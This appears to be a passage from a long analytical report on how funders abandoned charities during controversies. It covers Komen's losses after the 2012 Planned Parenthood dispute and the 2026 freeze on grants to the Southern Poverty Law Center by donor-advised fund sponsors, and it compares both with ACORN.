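Komen affiliates turned down about half a dozen other applications, mostly for lack of funds. In southeastern Virginia, for example, the local chapter had $523,000 for almost $700,000 in requests, and rejected a $36,350 request from Planned Parenthood. The head of that Planned Parenthood affiliate thought it had received "a fair shake." So the reversal restored most of the funding. Komen chapters also went on funding much the same work, which undercuts the claim that referral grants were the main problem, though few chapters would have wanted to refuse after the controversy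 that February.

### Two readings of the decision

In a book published that September, Handel argued that Komen was free to choose its grantees and had good reasons for choosing to spend the money on organizations that could provide mammograms themselves. She said women with breast cancer would have lost nothing, because Komen meant to redirect the funds. She also said Planned Parenthood broke the agreement to keep quiet and launched a "vicious mugging" over money it did not need.

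Other opponents of abortion agreed. Charmaine Yoest, president of Americans United for Life, called the campaign "an ugly and disgraceful shakedown." KFF Health News' *Analyzing The Komen Backtrack And The Coverage* quoted a commentator who thought it unthinkable that members of Congress would intervene over grants for pet rescue or whales.

Parts of this argument are strong. A funder has no duty to renew a grant, and a breast-cancer charity may reasonably prefer clinics with mammography equipment. A letter from 26 senators is also a lot of political pressure over the loss of $680,000.

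The charge of betrayal is harder to assess. Planned Parenthood denied going to the press. Its prepared fund and large first gift show that it expected the news to come out, but not that it tipped off the reporter. Komen had told more than 100 affiliates by then, and one senior official had resigned, so many people could have leaked the news. "Bullying" also seems a poor description of much of what followed, because most of the pressure came from donors and affiliates who threatened to withdraw their own money and cooperation, as Handel said Komen was free to do.

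Critics thought Komen had made a political decision and presented it as a neutral rule. The Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review's *The Susan G. Komen Foundation's Planned Parenthood Debacle* (2012) pointed out that the rule as written could apply to any grantee, but found it implausible that abortion had played no part. There is good evidence, and not only from anonymous sources, that Komen designed the rule with Planned Parenthood in mind. Handel wrote of the need to exit the Planned Parenthood controversy. Her publisher, Simon & Schuster, described the plan as seeking "neutral ground in the culture war by severing ties with Planned Parenthood."

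The evidence that Komen's leaders acted out of opposition to abortion is weaker. Handel opposed abortion, but the board approved the change, and Raffaelli's fear of losing donors is enough to explain its decision. The leaders may have sincerely considered the exit nonpolitical because they wanted to end a political problem. Planned Parenthood's supporters thought Komen was taking a side by giving the group's opponents what they had demanded for seven years. Handel came close to admitting the error when she told The Daily Beast that Komen, "by being so nonpolitical," had failed to assess the political risks.

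## What the dispute cost Komen and brought Planned Parenthood

Komen's board had feared that funding Planned Parenthood during a congressional investigation would drive away donors. In the fiscal year after Komen cut off the grants and then restored them, the contributions it received fell 22%, from about $164 million to $128 million. The Spokesman-Review's *Komen sees huge drop in donations after dispute* reported these figures from Komen's audited accounts.

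That $36 million was less than half of the total fall. Komen separately reports its revenue from Race for the Cure, a series of short local runs and walks, and the 3-Day, a series of 60-mile walks. Revenue from those events fell by another $50 million. Both figures include donated goods, mostly free advertising. Without donated goods, Komen's income from gifts, sponsorships and entry fees ("cash income" below, although it includes pledges) fell by $78 million.

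| Year ending in March | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, with donated goods | – | $164m | $128m | $111m |
| Race and 3-Day revenue, with donated goods | – | $258m | $208m | $180m |
| Cash income | $367m | $348m | $270m | $228m |
| Total net revenue | – | $399m | $325m | $287m |

The cash figures for 2011 and 2012 come from McCambridge (2014), and those for 2014 from Susan G. Komen's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*. Komen's spokeswoman, Andrea Rader, told The Cancer Letter (2014) that the effects of the controversy had begun to stabilize in late 2012 and early 2013. But cash income fell by another 15% in the year that began in April 2013. Komen held its events in about as many cities as before, so each event brought in less.

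In June 2013 Komen canceled its 3-Day walk in seven of 14 cities, starting in 2014. WORLD's *Susan G. Komen cutting 3-Day walks in half* reported that Komen gave low fundraising as the reason.

### Local races

Komen's losses first showed in its spring 2012 races. Contributions fell by 20% to 30% or more at many of the 56 local races held by mid-August, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen CEO's Resignation Only Makes Critics Angrier* (2012). Boston's 3-Day that July raised a third less than the year before. Registration for the Washington race fell from 40,000 to about 25,000, according to figures Townhall relayed (2012), though The Cancer Letter put the drop at no more than 30%.

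Some of the worst early figures probably overstated the damage. In November, *Austin Komen Fundraising Takes a Hit* (Smith, 2012) reported declines of 20% in Iowa, 30% in Colorado and 45% in Maryland. Austin had raised only 52% of its 2011 total, but it was still collecting donations for its 2012 race. The head of the Denver affiliate, Colorado's largest, later described only a "slight decrease." The NonProfit Times' *Komen Race Revenue Limping Along* reported that race revenue fell by about 15% on average across all of Komen's affiliates, and that four out of five reported a decline.

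Local directors disagreed about the cause. These accounts come from The NonProfit Times' *The Race For Revenue*:

| Affiliate | Result in 2012 | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon and Southwest Washington | Participants fell from 35,000 to 28,500, and money raised from $3.5 million to $2.85 million | Almost entirely the dispute |
| Maryland | Revenue from the October race fell by at least a third | Partly the dispute; perhaps also the economy and people tired of asking friends for money |
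| Denver | Slightly fewer participants and less revenue | Mostly the economy |
| Puget Sound (Seattle) | The race raised $1.1 million against a goal of $1.8 million | The affiliate lost support among people who did not know it well |

The Puget Sound affiliate also tracked fundraisers that other people ran on its behalf. Of 133 such events in 2012, 22 did not return the next year, and the affiliate blamed the national decision for 15 of those losses. It normally lost seven or eight events a year, so the excess was 14 or 15, which is consistent with the affiliate's explanation, though the sample is small.

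Komen did not always lose money where it lost supporters. Its San Diego director estimated that 10% of supporters cut ties, yet race revenue rose by about 15%. Fewer than 300 of the race's 12,000 participants raised $1.5 million of the $2.3 million total, so keeping them mattered far more to revenue than overall attendance did.

### Reputation and departures

Komen's reputation fell faster than its income. The polling firm Harris surveyed 37,500 people online about 79 nonprofits between January 31 and February 20, 2012. Komen had ranked first or second every year since Harris first included it in 2008, but in this poll it fell from second to 56th. The share of people with negative feelings about it rose from 4% to 18%, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012).

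Harris began the survey on the day the news broke, so it measured public anger near its peak and doesn't show how long the anger lasted. It also combined answers from before and after the reversal. But three other cancer charities, including the Breast Cancer Research Foundation, ranked in the top 12, so the public had not turned against cancer charities in general.

Many of Komen's leaders left. By late June, according to *What Will the Sum of Losses Be for Komen?* (McCambridge, 2012), they included Karen Handel, spokeswoman Leslie Aun and two other vice presidents, one of whom was in charge of major donors. At least six affiliates, including New York City, the largest, also lost their chief executives within six months. Komen paid nearly $400,000 in severance to four headquarters executives that fiscal year, most of it to its former president, Elizabeth Thompson. Some of these people may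 have left for unrelated reasons.

In August 2012 Komen announced that its founder, Nancy Brinker, would step down as chief executive. She stayed in the job until Komen named her successor, Judith Salerno, in 2013. According to Susan G. Komen's *Special Disclosure of Executive Compensation Information for 2013* (2013), she then became chair of global strategy at a salary of $390,000, down from $548,000, and kept her lifetime seat on the board.

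The change angered some donors it might have won back. Eve Ellis, a former board member of the New York affiliate who had given and helped raise $250,000, had stopped giving over the Planned Parenthood decision. She then started a petition to remove Brinker from her board role. Komen did give its affiliates more power, adding a second affiliate representative to the national board and creating a council through which affiliates could report to it.

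### How much of the fall the dispute caused

Rader blamed the dispute, the uncertain economy and competition from other charity events, according to The Christian Post. She told The Cancer Letter that Komen had often asked itself how much the dispute had cost but did not think it could calculate the amount.

She was right that the decline started earlier. Cash income fell by 5% in the year to March 2012, and total revenue by 9%. The dispute could affect only the last two months of that year, and affiliates held fewer than a dozen of their 133 races for 2012 before the financial year ended. Most of that year's fall must have had other causes. Any income lost to the dispute in those two months would make the following year's fall look smaller by lowering the figure it is compared with.

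The economy is a weaker explanation. Rader said Komen's fundraising had softened since the 2008 financial crisis, but the drop in the year to March 2012 was its first in at least six years. Komen's revenue had therefore grown throughout the recession, and it fell sharply once the economy was recovering.

Other charity events also did better than Komen's. The 30 largest fundraising event series in the United States raised $1.667 billion in 2013, 2.6% less than in 2012. Revenue fell by almost 16% at Komen's Race for the Cure and by almost 27% at its 3-Day, a combined drop of about $35.5 million. The Avon Walk for Breast Cancer, run by another charity, raised roughly $7 million less. These three series account for nearly all of the $44 million drop, so the other 27 together raised almost as much as in 2012.

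The Avon Walk is the most important comparison but the hardest to interpret. Its revenue fell by 15% even though Avon had no part in the dispute. The public may have been tiring of breast-cancer walks, in which case Komen's races would have lost about as much without the dispute. But David Hessekiel, whose organization compiled the event figures, suggested that people may have confused the charities and punished Avon for Komen's decision. If so, the dispute partly caused the Avon Walk's decline.

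This comparison covers the second year after the dispute, since both 2012 and 2013 came after it. There is no equally good comparison for the first year, but the three simple assumptions below give a range:

| Komen's cash income without the dispute | Expected, year to March 2013 | Loss caused by the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Level with the year before | $348m | $78m |
| Down 5%, as in the year before | $330m | $60m |
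| Down 15%, like the Avon Walk in 2013 | $296m | $26m |

The middle estimate is probably the most reasonable because it allows for the decline that had already begun. The lowest applies another charity's results from a different year to all of Komen's income, including gifts unrelated to walks. None of the estimates includes losses after March 2013.

Komen never returned to its former size. In the year to March 2025, it received $103.6 million on the comparable line of its accounts, about 70% less than in the year to March 2012, even before adjusting for inflation. Its total revenue was $136.5 million, and it held the 3-Day in only four cities, according to Susan G. Komen's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

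The dispute probably does not account for all of Komen's lost revenue. ProPublica's *Susan G Komen Breast Cancer Foundation* collects the tax filings of Komen's headquarters, which exclude what separate affiliates raised. Headquarters revenue fell from $197 million in the year to March 2012 to $123 million two years later, then stayed near that level until 2016. The next year it dropped by 43%, to $70 million. Donors angered by the dispute are unlikely to have waited five years to leave, so something else probably caused most of the second drop, though the filings give no reason for it. By 2023 headquarters revenue had recovered to $108 million.

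### The cost of leaving and the cost of reversing

Komen's withdrawal of funding angered supporters of Planned Parenthood, and its reversal three days after the news broke angered opponents of abortion. Both groups had reason to stop donating, and Komen's accounts combine the losses from the two.

Suppose that Komen would have lost an amount *A* from Planned Parenthood's supporters if it had stood by its decision. The reversal saved a share *w* of that amount but cost Komen another amount, *B*, from opponents of abortion. The total loss is then

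(1 − *w*) × *A* + *B*

and the reversal saved money only if *w* × *A* was greater than *B*. A total loss of $60 million could mean that *A* was $100 million, that the reversal saved half of it, and that *B* was $10 million. In that case the reversal left Komen $40 million better off. But *A* could also have been $60 million and *B* $30 million, and then saving half of *A* would have gained Komen nothing.

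Dan Germain of Talisma Fundraising, a software company, thought Komen had alienated both sides and might have attracted strong opponents of Planned Parenthood if its leaders had "stuck to their guns." A Baptist Press article carried by Townhall predicted that donations from opponents of abortion would decline after the reversal. Brinker said donations had doubled in the first two days, and some of those new donors presumably felt betrayed when Komen reversed its decision on the third.

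The limited evidence suggests that more of the money Komen lost came from Planned Parenthood's supporters than from its opponents. The most committed opponents of abortion had been boycotting Komen for years, so they had little left to withdraw. Ellis, the major donor who explained her reasons publicly, left because of Komen's original decision. Komen also lost heavily in some strongly Democratic areas, including Washington, Seattle and especially the San Francisco Bay Area, where the affiliate lost 60% of its race revenue. But participation also fell sharply in Tucson and St. Louis, and revenue rose in San Diego, so geography is only a rough guide.

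Some people may have objected mainly to how Komen handled the dispute. Three weeks after the reversal, it was running an online poll to learn how best to apologize, asking people to rate how believable various statements were. Experts quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Komen Fund’s Attempt to Reassure Donors Stumbles, Experts Say* (2012) thought the poll might make donors angrier. Corporate partners also had to deal with the public's anger. Executives at the battery maker Energizer spent considerable time answering complaints about abortion, according to KCUR's *Halos Can Turn To Horns, Corporate Donors Find* (2012).

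Even if the reversal was the better choice, it did not repair the damage. Peggy Morrison Outon, who ran a center for nonprofit management in Pittsburgh, doubted that restoring the grants had given donors a reason to care about Komen again. Whatever Komen decided, supporters who had enjoyed its races without thinking about abortion now had to think about it.

### The loss beside the grants

Komen gave Planned Parenthood $680,000 in 2011. The $36 million fall in contributions was more than 50 times that amount, and the total fall in cash income was about 115 times. The lowest estimate of the dispute's share, $26 million, was still 38 times the grants. Even if the dispute caused only 1% of the fall in cash income, it cost Komen more than the 2011 grants.

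These ratios show how badly Komen misjudged the risk, but they do not fully measure its mistake. Komen planned to give the $680,000 to other organizations, so withdrawing would not have saved money. It is fairer to compare Komen's losses with those it would have suffered by continuing to fund Planned Parenthood, which Handel thought could be severe.

In the year to March 2012, Catholic bishops and a Southern Baptist publisher withdrew support from Komen, and its cash income fell by $19 million. This gives a rough idea of what Komen stood to lose by continuing to fund Planned Parenthood. Even if opponents of abortion had caused the entire fall, which is very unlikely, the loss would have been smaller than the lowest estimate of what the dispute cost Komen. The congressional investigation might have increased the pressure in later years, so this does not prove that continuing the funding would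 always have been cheaper.

Much of the loss fell on the people Komen's grants served. Komen's spending on awards and grants dropped from $119 million in the year to March 2013 to $87 million in the next. Its spending on health screening fell by $17.5 million, about 26 times the amount of its Planned Parenthood grants. Komen remained financially sound because it cut its expenses. Its net assets were about $199 million in March 2012 and $196 million two years later.

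### Planned Parenthood's gain

Planned Parenthood raised more than $3 million in about a week, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That was over four times what Komen had given it in 2011, and Komen resumed most of its grants that spring. But the gain was small compared with Planned Parenthood's annual budget of about $1 billion. The money came from a national emergency appeal, so it may not have reached the local clinics that depended most on Komen.

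It is unclear whether the new donors kept giving. Fundraising advisers urged Planned Parenthood to thank them, visit the largest ones and avoid seeming to exploit the dispute. One drawback of the publicity was that it drew attention to Planned Parenthood's lack of mammogram services, which its opponents readily repeated.

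## The Southern Poverty Law Center in 2026: donor-advised funds stop grants

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil-rights organization in Montgomery, Alabama, has won lawsuits against the Ku Klux Klan and publishes a map of what it considers hate groups. For decades it also paid informants inside some extremist groups. On April 21, 2026, a federal grand jury charged it with defrauding its donors through those payments. By May 1, newspapers had reported that the three largest sponsors of donor-advised funds, the accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities, had stopped sending it money.

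### The criminal case

The indictment had 11 counts: six of wire fraud, four of making false statements to a bank and one of conspiracy to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Grand Jury Charges Southern Poverty Law Center for Wire Fraud* put the payments at more than $3 million between 2014 and 2023. In June prosecutors obtained a revised indictment, also with 11 counts, that went back to 2010 and raised the sum to about $4.1 million.

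The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that donors gave money to help "dismantle" extremist groups without knowing that some of it went to those groups' leaders and organizers. One Aryan Nations leader allegedly told the SPLC he wanted to leave the movement, and an employee then offered him about $2,500 a month to stay. Other informants allegedly spent the money on recruiting and on materials for cross burnings. Prosecutors also say that employees hid the payments by opening bank accounts for nonexistent businesses, such as "Rare Books Warehouse." The case depends on what the SPLC told its donors and its banks. Paying informants is not in itself the basis of the charges, as CBS News' *Justice Dept. says it has obtained superseding indictment* pointed out.

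The SPLC pleaded not guilty on May 7. Its lawyers say the informants helped it protect its staff and gather intelligence, which it often shared with the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The SPLC has since ended the program. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said on television that the government had no information that the SPLC had shared what it learned. He later called the sharing "well-documented," according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Clarifies Remarks on Southern Poverty Law Center Charges*. His concession supports the SPLC's account of why it ran the program but does not settle whether donors or banks were misled.

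Several former federal prosecutors consider the case weak. Just Security's *If Federal Courts Don’t Trust Trump’s DOJ, Should Civil Rights Funders?*, which is highly critical of the Justice Department, collects their objections. Prosecutors identified no donor who claims to have been misled. The six wire-fraud counts cover transfers totaling only $13,905, made on one day in April 2023. Prosecutors themselves say that the SPLC's chief executive and board chair confirmed to a bank in 2021 that the accounts belonged to the SPLC's operations. The small sum is the least persuasive of these objections, because prosecutors do not have to charge every transfer in an alleged scheme.

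The SPLC asked the court to dismiss the case as a vindictive prosecution. Judge Emily Marks refused on August 7, ruling that the SPLC had not produced evidence of the essential elements of such a claim. She considered only whether the decision to prosecute was unconstitutional, not whether the charges were true, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center*.

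Five days later, prosecutors announced a third version of the indictment. It had 14 counts and added a second defendant, former SPLC official Heidi Beirich, whom they charged with three counts of conspiracy. They allege that she oversaw payments to an informant inside the neo-Nazi National Alliance while in a romantic relationship with the informant, and that about $140,000 of donors' money reached the couple's joint accounts. Her lawyer, Michael Proctor, said she was innocent and called the charges politically motivated, according to the Daily Journal's *Former SPLC intelligence chief Beirich charged in donor-fraud case* (2026). Beirich pleaded not guilty on August 25.

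News reports disagree about Beirich's former job, but she almost certainly directed the Intelligence Project, the SPLC's unit for monitoring extremists. The Daily Journal says she held that post from 2012 to 2019. Goudsward (2026), in *US Justice Department charges former Southern Poverty Law Center executive*, and Deese (2026), in *Former SPLC chief financial officer pleads not guilty in donor fraud case*, called her the SPLC's former chief financial officer. The Associated Press did too at first, in ABC News' *Ex-law center official charged in criminal case against group* (2026), but in a later version Kunzelman and Chandler dropped that title and wrote that she appeared to be "Employee-2" in the June indictment. In that indictment, prosecutors distinguished Employee-2, who later directed the Intelligence Project, from "Employee-1," who later became chief financial officer. The allegations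 about the relationship and the joint accounts concern Employee-2.

The court had scheduled the trial for October 5, but Beirich asked for more time to prepare. The SPLC then asked for a separate trial, arguing that any delay would damage its reputation. Marks refused, according to The Daily Signal's *Judge Rejects Leftist Group’s Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO*. The charges remain unproven, and the trial had not begun by November 20, when Unruh (2026) reported in *‘Jury nullification’* that the Justice Department had warned the judge about the SPLC trying to gain sympathy at trial.

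### Three sponsors stop grants within ten days

The New York Times reported on April 29 that Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable would not allow donations to the SPLC, according to Charity Navigator's *Southern Poverty Law Center*. The Times reported on May 1 that DAFgiving360, the sponsor affiliated with the brokerage Charles Schwab, had also halted them. The sponsors may have made their decisions before these reports appeared.

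Fidelity told one donor that the SPLC was ineligible "during the ongoing investigation." Vanguard wrote to another that the SPLC faced allegations or charges that might call into question its ability to carry out its charitable purpose. Nonprofit Law Blog's *DAFs and Southern Poverty Law Center* reprinted both messages from the Times.

The sponsors say such decisions follow standing policies, which ProPublica compared in an August 2026 investigation. Vanguard pauses grants when a charity faces formal charges. Fidelity and DAFgiving360 say only that they may stop grants when a government or law enforcement agency investigates a charity.

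*The Shameful Hypocrisy of Schwab's Donor-Advised Fund Affiliate* says that DAFgiving360 stopped grants after Fidelity and Vanguard did. It may have been following them, but a two-day gap between newspaper stories is weak evidence of that, since all three sponsors learned of the same indictment at the same time. Vanguard's rule would have applied whatever its competitors did, while Fidelity and DAFgiving360 had a choice. DAFgiving360 may have found it easier to stop once the other two had, and riskier to be the only one of the three still making grants, though there is no public evidence that it reasoned this way.

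The freeze may have spread from one sponsor to another, but it did not reach the whole industry. Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that also manages donor-advised funds, said it would continue to let its donors support the SPLC. According to Nonprofit Law Blog, only a few others publicly expressed support. Just Security noted that no halt had been publicly reported at the funds offered through Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, although that does not prove that they made grants. Free Your DAF's *A Toolkit for DAF Holders*, part of a campaign against the freeze, claims that "others" besides the three sponsors had frozen grants, but does not name them.

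### Overruling the donors

The three sponsors stopped grants that their account holders still wanted to make, whereas a foundation that drops a grantee is deciding how to use its own grants budget. Sponsors rarely do this. Vanguard says it denies fewer than half a percent of donors' recommendations each year.

The donors cannot take their money back, and some had contributed several years' worth of giving at once to get a larger tax deduction. Suppose a donor put $10,000 into a Fidelity account and meant to send half of it to the SPLC. To make that gift now, the donor must either find another $5,000 and leave the original $5,000 in the account for other charities, or take the time and effort to move the balance to a sponsor that still allows the grant.

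A drop in grants from these accounts therefore does not show that donors have lost confidence in the SPLC. Dawn Piccolo, a retired senior vice president of Fidelity Investments who has had an account since the 1990s, wrote to Fidelity Charitable that the SPLC "has not been found guilty of anything." She told ProPublica that she never received a thorough explanation.

### The sponsors' case

The Chronicle of Philanthropy has explained that the sponsors legally own the money, so they are ultimately responsible for determining whether it goes to a proper charitable purpose. Vanguard called its decision a "procedural pause" that applied objective criteria and was "not a value judgment." DAFgiving360 said it applied its policies consistently, whatever a charity's politics.

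A fixed rule has advantages for an organization with customers of every political view. If Vanguard had to decide which indictments were politically motivated, each decision would look partisan to someone. The charges against the SPLC also concern the misuse of donations, which is more relevant to a grantmaker than a building permit dispute, so a sponsor might reasonably want to wait for the evidence.

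Deone Powell, a former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable, told ProPublica that sponsors see these decisions as a way to protect their own brands, not as moral policing. He said they also worry about precedent, since one decision can affect thousands of later recommendations. By his account, sponsors can stop grants without forming a view on whether the SPLC is guilty.

The law did not require the freeze. Donors can rely on a charity's tax-exempt status until the IRS announces that it has revoked it, which it has not done for the SPLC. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, thinks it would be wisest for sponsors to follow the IRS list. He asked whether they would otherwise stop grants whenever any of thousands of county prosecutors brought an indictment. His rule would be simple and would give a charity the protection of an audit before it lost grants. But it would not entirely remove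 politics, because President Trump has directed the IRS, the FBI and the Justice Department to investigate nonprofits and their funders.

Some opponents of the freeze have previously wanted sponsors to overrule donors. In *Tell corporate charities*, the racial-justice group Color Of Change petitioned the same three sponsors to block grants to hate groups. Amazon's charitable program used the SPLC's own list to exclude organizations. Someone can consistently want sponsors to judge a group by its known conduct but not by an unproven accusation. But anyone who takes that position accepts that a sponsor may sometimes refuse a donor's choice, so the dispute is about what should justify a refusal.

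### ProPublica's findings on uneven treatment

ProPublica compared the sponsors' policies and grant records with government actions against dozens of nonprofits. It found that Fidelity and DAFgiving360 had kept making grants to several organizations under the kinds of investigation that their policies list as grounds for stopping them.

| Organization | Government action | Grants that continued |
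|---|---|---|
| Providence, a Catholic hospital system | Washington State sued it in 2022 over its billing of low-income patients; it later agreed to $150 million in refunds and debt relief, without admitting wrongdoing | Fidelity and DAFgiving360 |
| Grand Canyon University | Federal agencies fined it $38 million and sued it over its advertising and sales calls, then dropped both actions | Fidelity and DAFgiving360 |
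| IDEA Public Schools, a Texas charter network | The state investigated lavish spending from 2021 to 2024; the network had to repay $28.7 million | Fidelity |
| VDARE Foundation, publisher of a white nationalist website | New York began investigating its use of charitable assets in 2022 and sued in 2025 | DAFgiving360, which later removed it at an undisclosed date |

At least 20 universities under federal investigation also remained on the two sponsors' lists of eligible charities.

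Unlike the SPLC, none of the four organizations in the table faced a criminal indictment in these cases. That difference would justify treating them differently under Vanguard's rule, and ProPublica did not accuse Vanguard of inconsistency. It is a weaker justification for Fidelity, which told its donor that the problem was an ongoing investigation. By that standard, Providence and IDEA should also have been ineligible. The word "may" in Fidelity's policy could allow the different treatment, but it does not explain why Fidelity stopped one charity's grants and not another's.

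ProPublica found no evidence that the sponsors favored one political side. It used an internal Fidelity tool to identify 22 nonprofits that Fidelity had once funded but no longer listed, each raising at least $1 million a year. They included the conservative Epoch Times, pro-Israel groups and a progressive organization with alleged ties to a Palestinian group. Seven of the 22 answered ProPublica's questions, and four of those said Fidelity had given them an unclear reason or none. But Fidelity told one group that sends aid to Ukraine that it did not consider the group's work humanitarian. A source said donors could still request grants to unlisted charities by entering the tax details themselves, but Fidelity turned down both donors whose attempts ProPublica reviewed.

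Two charities that support Palestinian causes disappeared from Fidelity's donation portal after Republican lawmakers wrote to the IRS asking it to investigate them. Fidelity would not say whether the letters played a part. Samuel Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, warned that a hostile legislator could use such letters to harm a charity "without having to prove anything."

### The campaign against the sponsors

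On May 5 a group of donors, foundations and financial advisers asked the sponsors to reverse the freeze. In an open letter, the Democracy Alliance's *Major Donors, Donor Networks, and Foundations Call on Fidelity, Vanguard* (2026), they said they were prepared to advise their clients and members to reconsider doing business with the three firms. Sixteen Democratic state attorneys general objected on May 21 in a letter published as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Donor-Advised Fund Restrictions Affecting Southern Poverty Law Center* (2026). They feared the freeze would help "sham investigations" suppress charities. By August the sponsors had not replied. On June 9 House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the heads of the sponsors' parent companies.

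Free Your DAF gave account holders scripts for complaining and advice on moving their money. New York University law professors Harvey Dale, Daniel Hemel and Jill Manny made a related argument in an article summarized in TaxProf Blog's *DAF Sponsors Should Stand Up for Nonprofit Sector Independence* (2026). According to Just Security, they pointed out that donors could switch to sponsors with more coherent criteria.

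Color Of Change concentrated on Fidelity. It had more than 40,000 signatures when it prepared to lobby the October board meeting, according to its *Fidelity is Blocking Civil Rights Funding*. Fidelity was still blocking the grants in mid-November, when Color Of Change delivered nearly 60,000 signatures to the company's Boston headquarters and advertised in Times Square, according to its *Fidelity is helping Trump blacklist civil rights groups*.

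There is no sign that the campaign has changed any of the three sponsors' policies, and the amount of money that has left them is not public. Piccolo has stopped adding to her account and plans to move the balance, but one customer's decision is weak evidence of what others are doing. Powell did not expect public criticism to bring immediate change, because the sponsors are tied to cautious financial companies. He thought pressure from large account holders might work eventually.

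The SPLC is also a very small part of the sponsors' business. It received $20 million through them over three years, or about $6.7 million a year. The three sponsors distributed more than $30 billion in 2025, so the SPLC's yearly average equals about 22 cents of every $1,000. Unless many donors move their accounts because of the freeze, the sponsors lose almost nothing by continuing it.

### Whether the SPLC can survive the freeze

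The three sponsors supplied roughly 7% of the SPLC's contributions in 2025. Seven months without their grants would cost the SPLC about $3.9 million, based on the three-year average. The actual loss is probably smaller, since some donors will have given directly or through another sponsor.

The SPLC can easily afford to lose the sponsors' grants. Its net assets were $787 million in 2023, according to tax filings quoted in the indictment. Nonprofit Law Blog put its endowment at more than $738 million and noted that nearly 99.4% of it was free of legal restrictions on current use. That unrestricted portion, about $734 million, could replace the sponsors' grants for 110 years. Even with no income, the SPLC could spend $129 million a year, the amount of its 2023 revenue, for more than five and a half years. These figures predate the indictment and do not account for legal bills or investment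 losses.

The charges' effect on direct donations is harder to judge. ProPublica wrote in August that the threat to the SPLC's funding had not come from individual donors who stopped giving, but it gave no total for donations since April. Neither ProPublica nor Just Security reported any layoffs caused by the freeze.

A conviction would be more dangerous to the SPLC than the freeze. Prosecutors have filed two forfeiture actions to recover what they call the proceeds of the fraud, and the Justice Department says a conviction would mean forfeiting the financial gains from it. A freeze would be more dangerous for a charity that relied as heavily on the three sponsors but had only a month or two of reserves, since it might have to cut staff long before its case reached a jury.

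## Comparing the cases: whether exits spread and what funders paid

ACORN, Planned Parenthood and the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) all lost funders during a public controversy, but only ACORN kept losing them until it closed.

| | ACORN, 2008–2010 | Planned Parenthood, 2012 | SPLC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Disclosure of an embezzlement in June 2008; undercover videos from September 2009 | A congressional inquiry and Komen's new grant rule | Federal indictment on April 21 |
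| First to leave | The Catholic program and Needmor in June 2008; the Census Bureau a day after the first video | Komen | Fidelity Charitable and Vanguard Charitable |
| Time to later exits | About four months to Ford's; after the videos, four days to the Senate's vote and at most 20 to the Service Employees union's suspension | No known later exits | Two days, going by press reports |
| Income at risk | 10% of the stated budget from the federal government, plus an unknown share from foundations, unions and banks | Less than 0.1% | About 7% of contributions |
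| Own supporters | Up to 500,000 members, most of whom did not pay full dues | Gave more than $3 million in about a week | Many moved to give for its legal defense; nearly 60,000 people signed a petition |
| Reserves | Significant debts by October 2008 | Not tested; annual budget of about $1 billion | About $734 million free of legal restrictions |
| Outcome | Closed in 2010 | Komen reversed its decision three days after the news broke | Still operating; the freeze continued in mid-November |

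ACORN was in the weakest position on nearly every measure, so these cases can't show which weakness mattered most. Its supporters were numerous but had little money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Organizers Mobilize to Restore Group’s Credibility* (2009) reports that in October 2009 ACORN asked its clients to work phone banks and speak up for it at community meetings, which could help its reputation but couldn't pay its staff. The SPLC's supporters had money, and many moved to help pay for its legal defense, according to Fox Business' *Fidelity, Vanguard reportedly pause SPLC grants after federal fraud charges*.

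Reserves also affect whether exits spread. A foundation considering a grant to the SPLC can be fairly sure that the organization will still exist in a year, whatever other funders do, but ACORN's funders could not assume that in late 2009.

### Whether later funders followed earlier ones

Funders openly cited an earlier exit mainly when the earlier funder had legal power over them. NeighborWorks, the city of New Orleans and a contractor in Washington State all held back money from ACORN's affiliates because Congress had cut off ACORN's federal funding. ACORN said several banks also feared losing access to federal programs. In these cases, exits spread because of legal risk rather than anyone's judgment of the grantee.

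No foundation that left ACORN is on record citing another foundation as a reason, but this is only weak evidence that the exits didn't spread. Ford, Marguerite Casey and Mott all cited ACORN's finances and management. Dreier, who had studied the 2008 press coverage, said in January 2010 that the foundations had cut ACORN off "at the knees," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California ACORN breaks off into new nonprofit group*. He was describing the damage they did, not how they made their decisions.

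DAFgiving360, the Schwab-affiliated sponsor, stopped grants to the SPLC later the same week. Its spokeswoman cited a policy that lets it suspend grants when a body that oversees a charity announces an investigation, according to the Miami Herald's *Schwab affiliate halts customer donations to Southern Poverty Law Center*. The sponsor did not cite Fidelity or Vanguard. The policy as described fits the IRS or a state charity regulator better than a criminal prosecutor, so the sponsor seems to have read it broadly.

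No other large sponsor publicly joined the three big ones in the seven months after the first reports, although Free Your DAF warns that others follow when these three give in to political pressure. Joe Goldman, president of the Democracy Fund, told ProPublica he thought the three were applying old rules to new circumstances, not acting in bad faith. His foundation opposes the freeze, so his view is good support for a common shock.

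Some of the SPLC's supporters also seem afraid to be publicly associated with it. A Democracy Fund letter supporting the SPLC and objecting to the freeze drew more than 120 signatories, but some funders signed anonymously, according to Nonprofit Law Blog.

A later retreat is harder to classify. Cathell (2026), in *Companies scrap SPLC’s ‘hate groups’ corporate-giving screening tool*, reported in late October that major corporations had stopped using the SPLC's list of hate groups to vet charities for their giving programs. The SPLC lost influence rather than a grant. The retreat came six months after the first indictment and two months after the third, so the companies could have been reacting to the new charges, to political pressure or to each other.

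### Leaving before the facts and returning after them

The funders that left ACORN in June 2008 were responding to a theft that ACORN had admitted. Most later exits came before anyone had established the facts. Congress and the union acted before Harshbarger had reported on the videos, Komen acted on an inquiry that had found nothing, and the three sponsors acted on an untested indictment.

Vanguard's rule required a pause whatever other funders did, so early exits are not by themselves evidence of contagion. The SPLC had ranked among the top ten recipients at at least two of the three sponsors, according to Just Security. The sponsors had years of experience with the SPLC but evidently did not weigh that experience against the charges.

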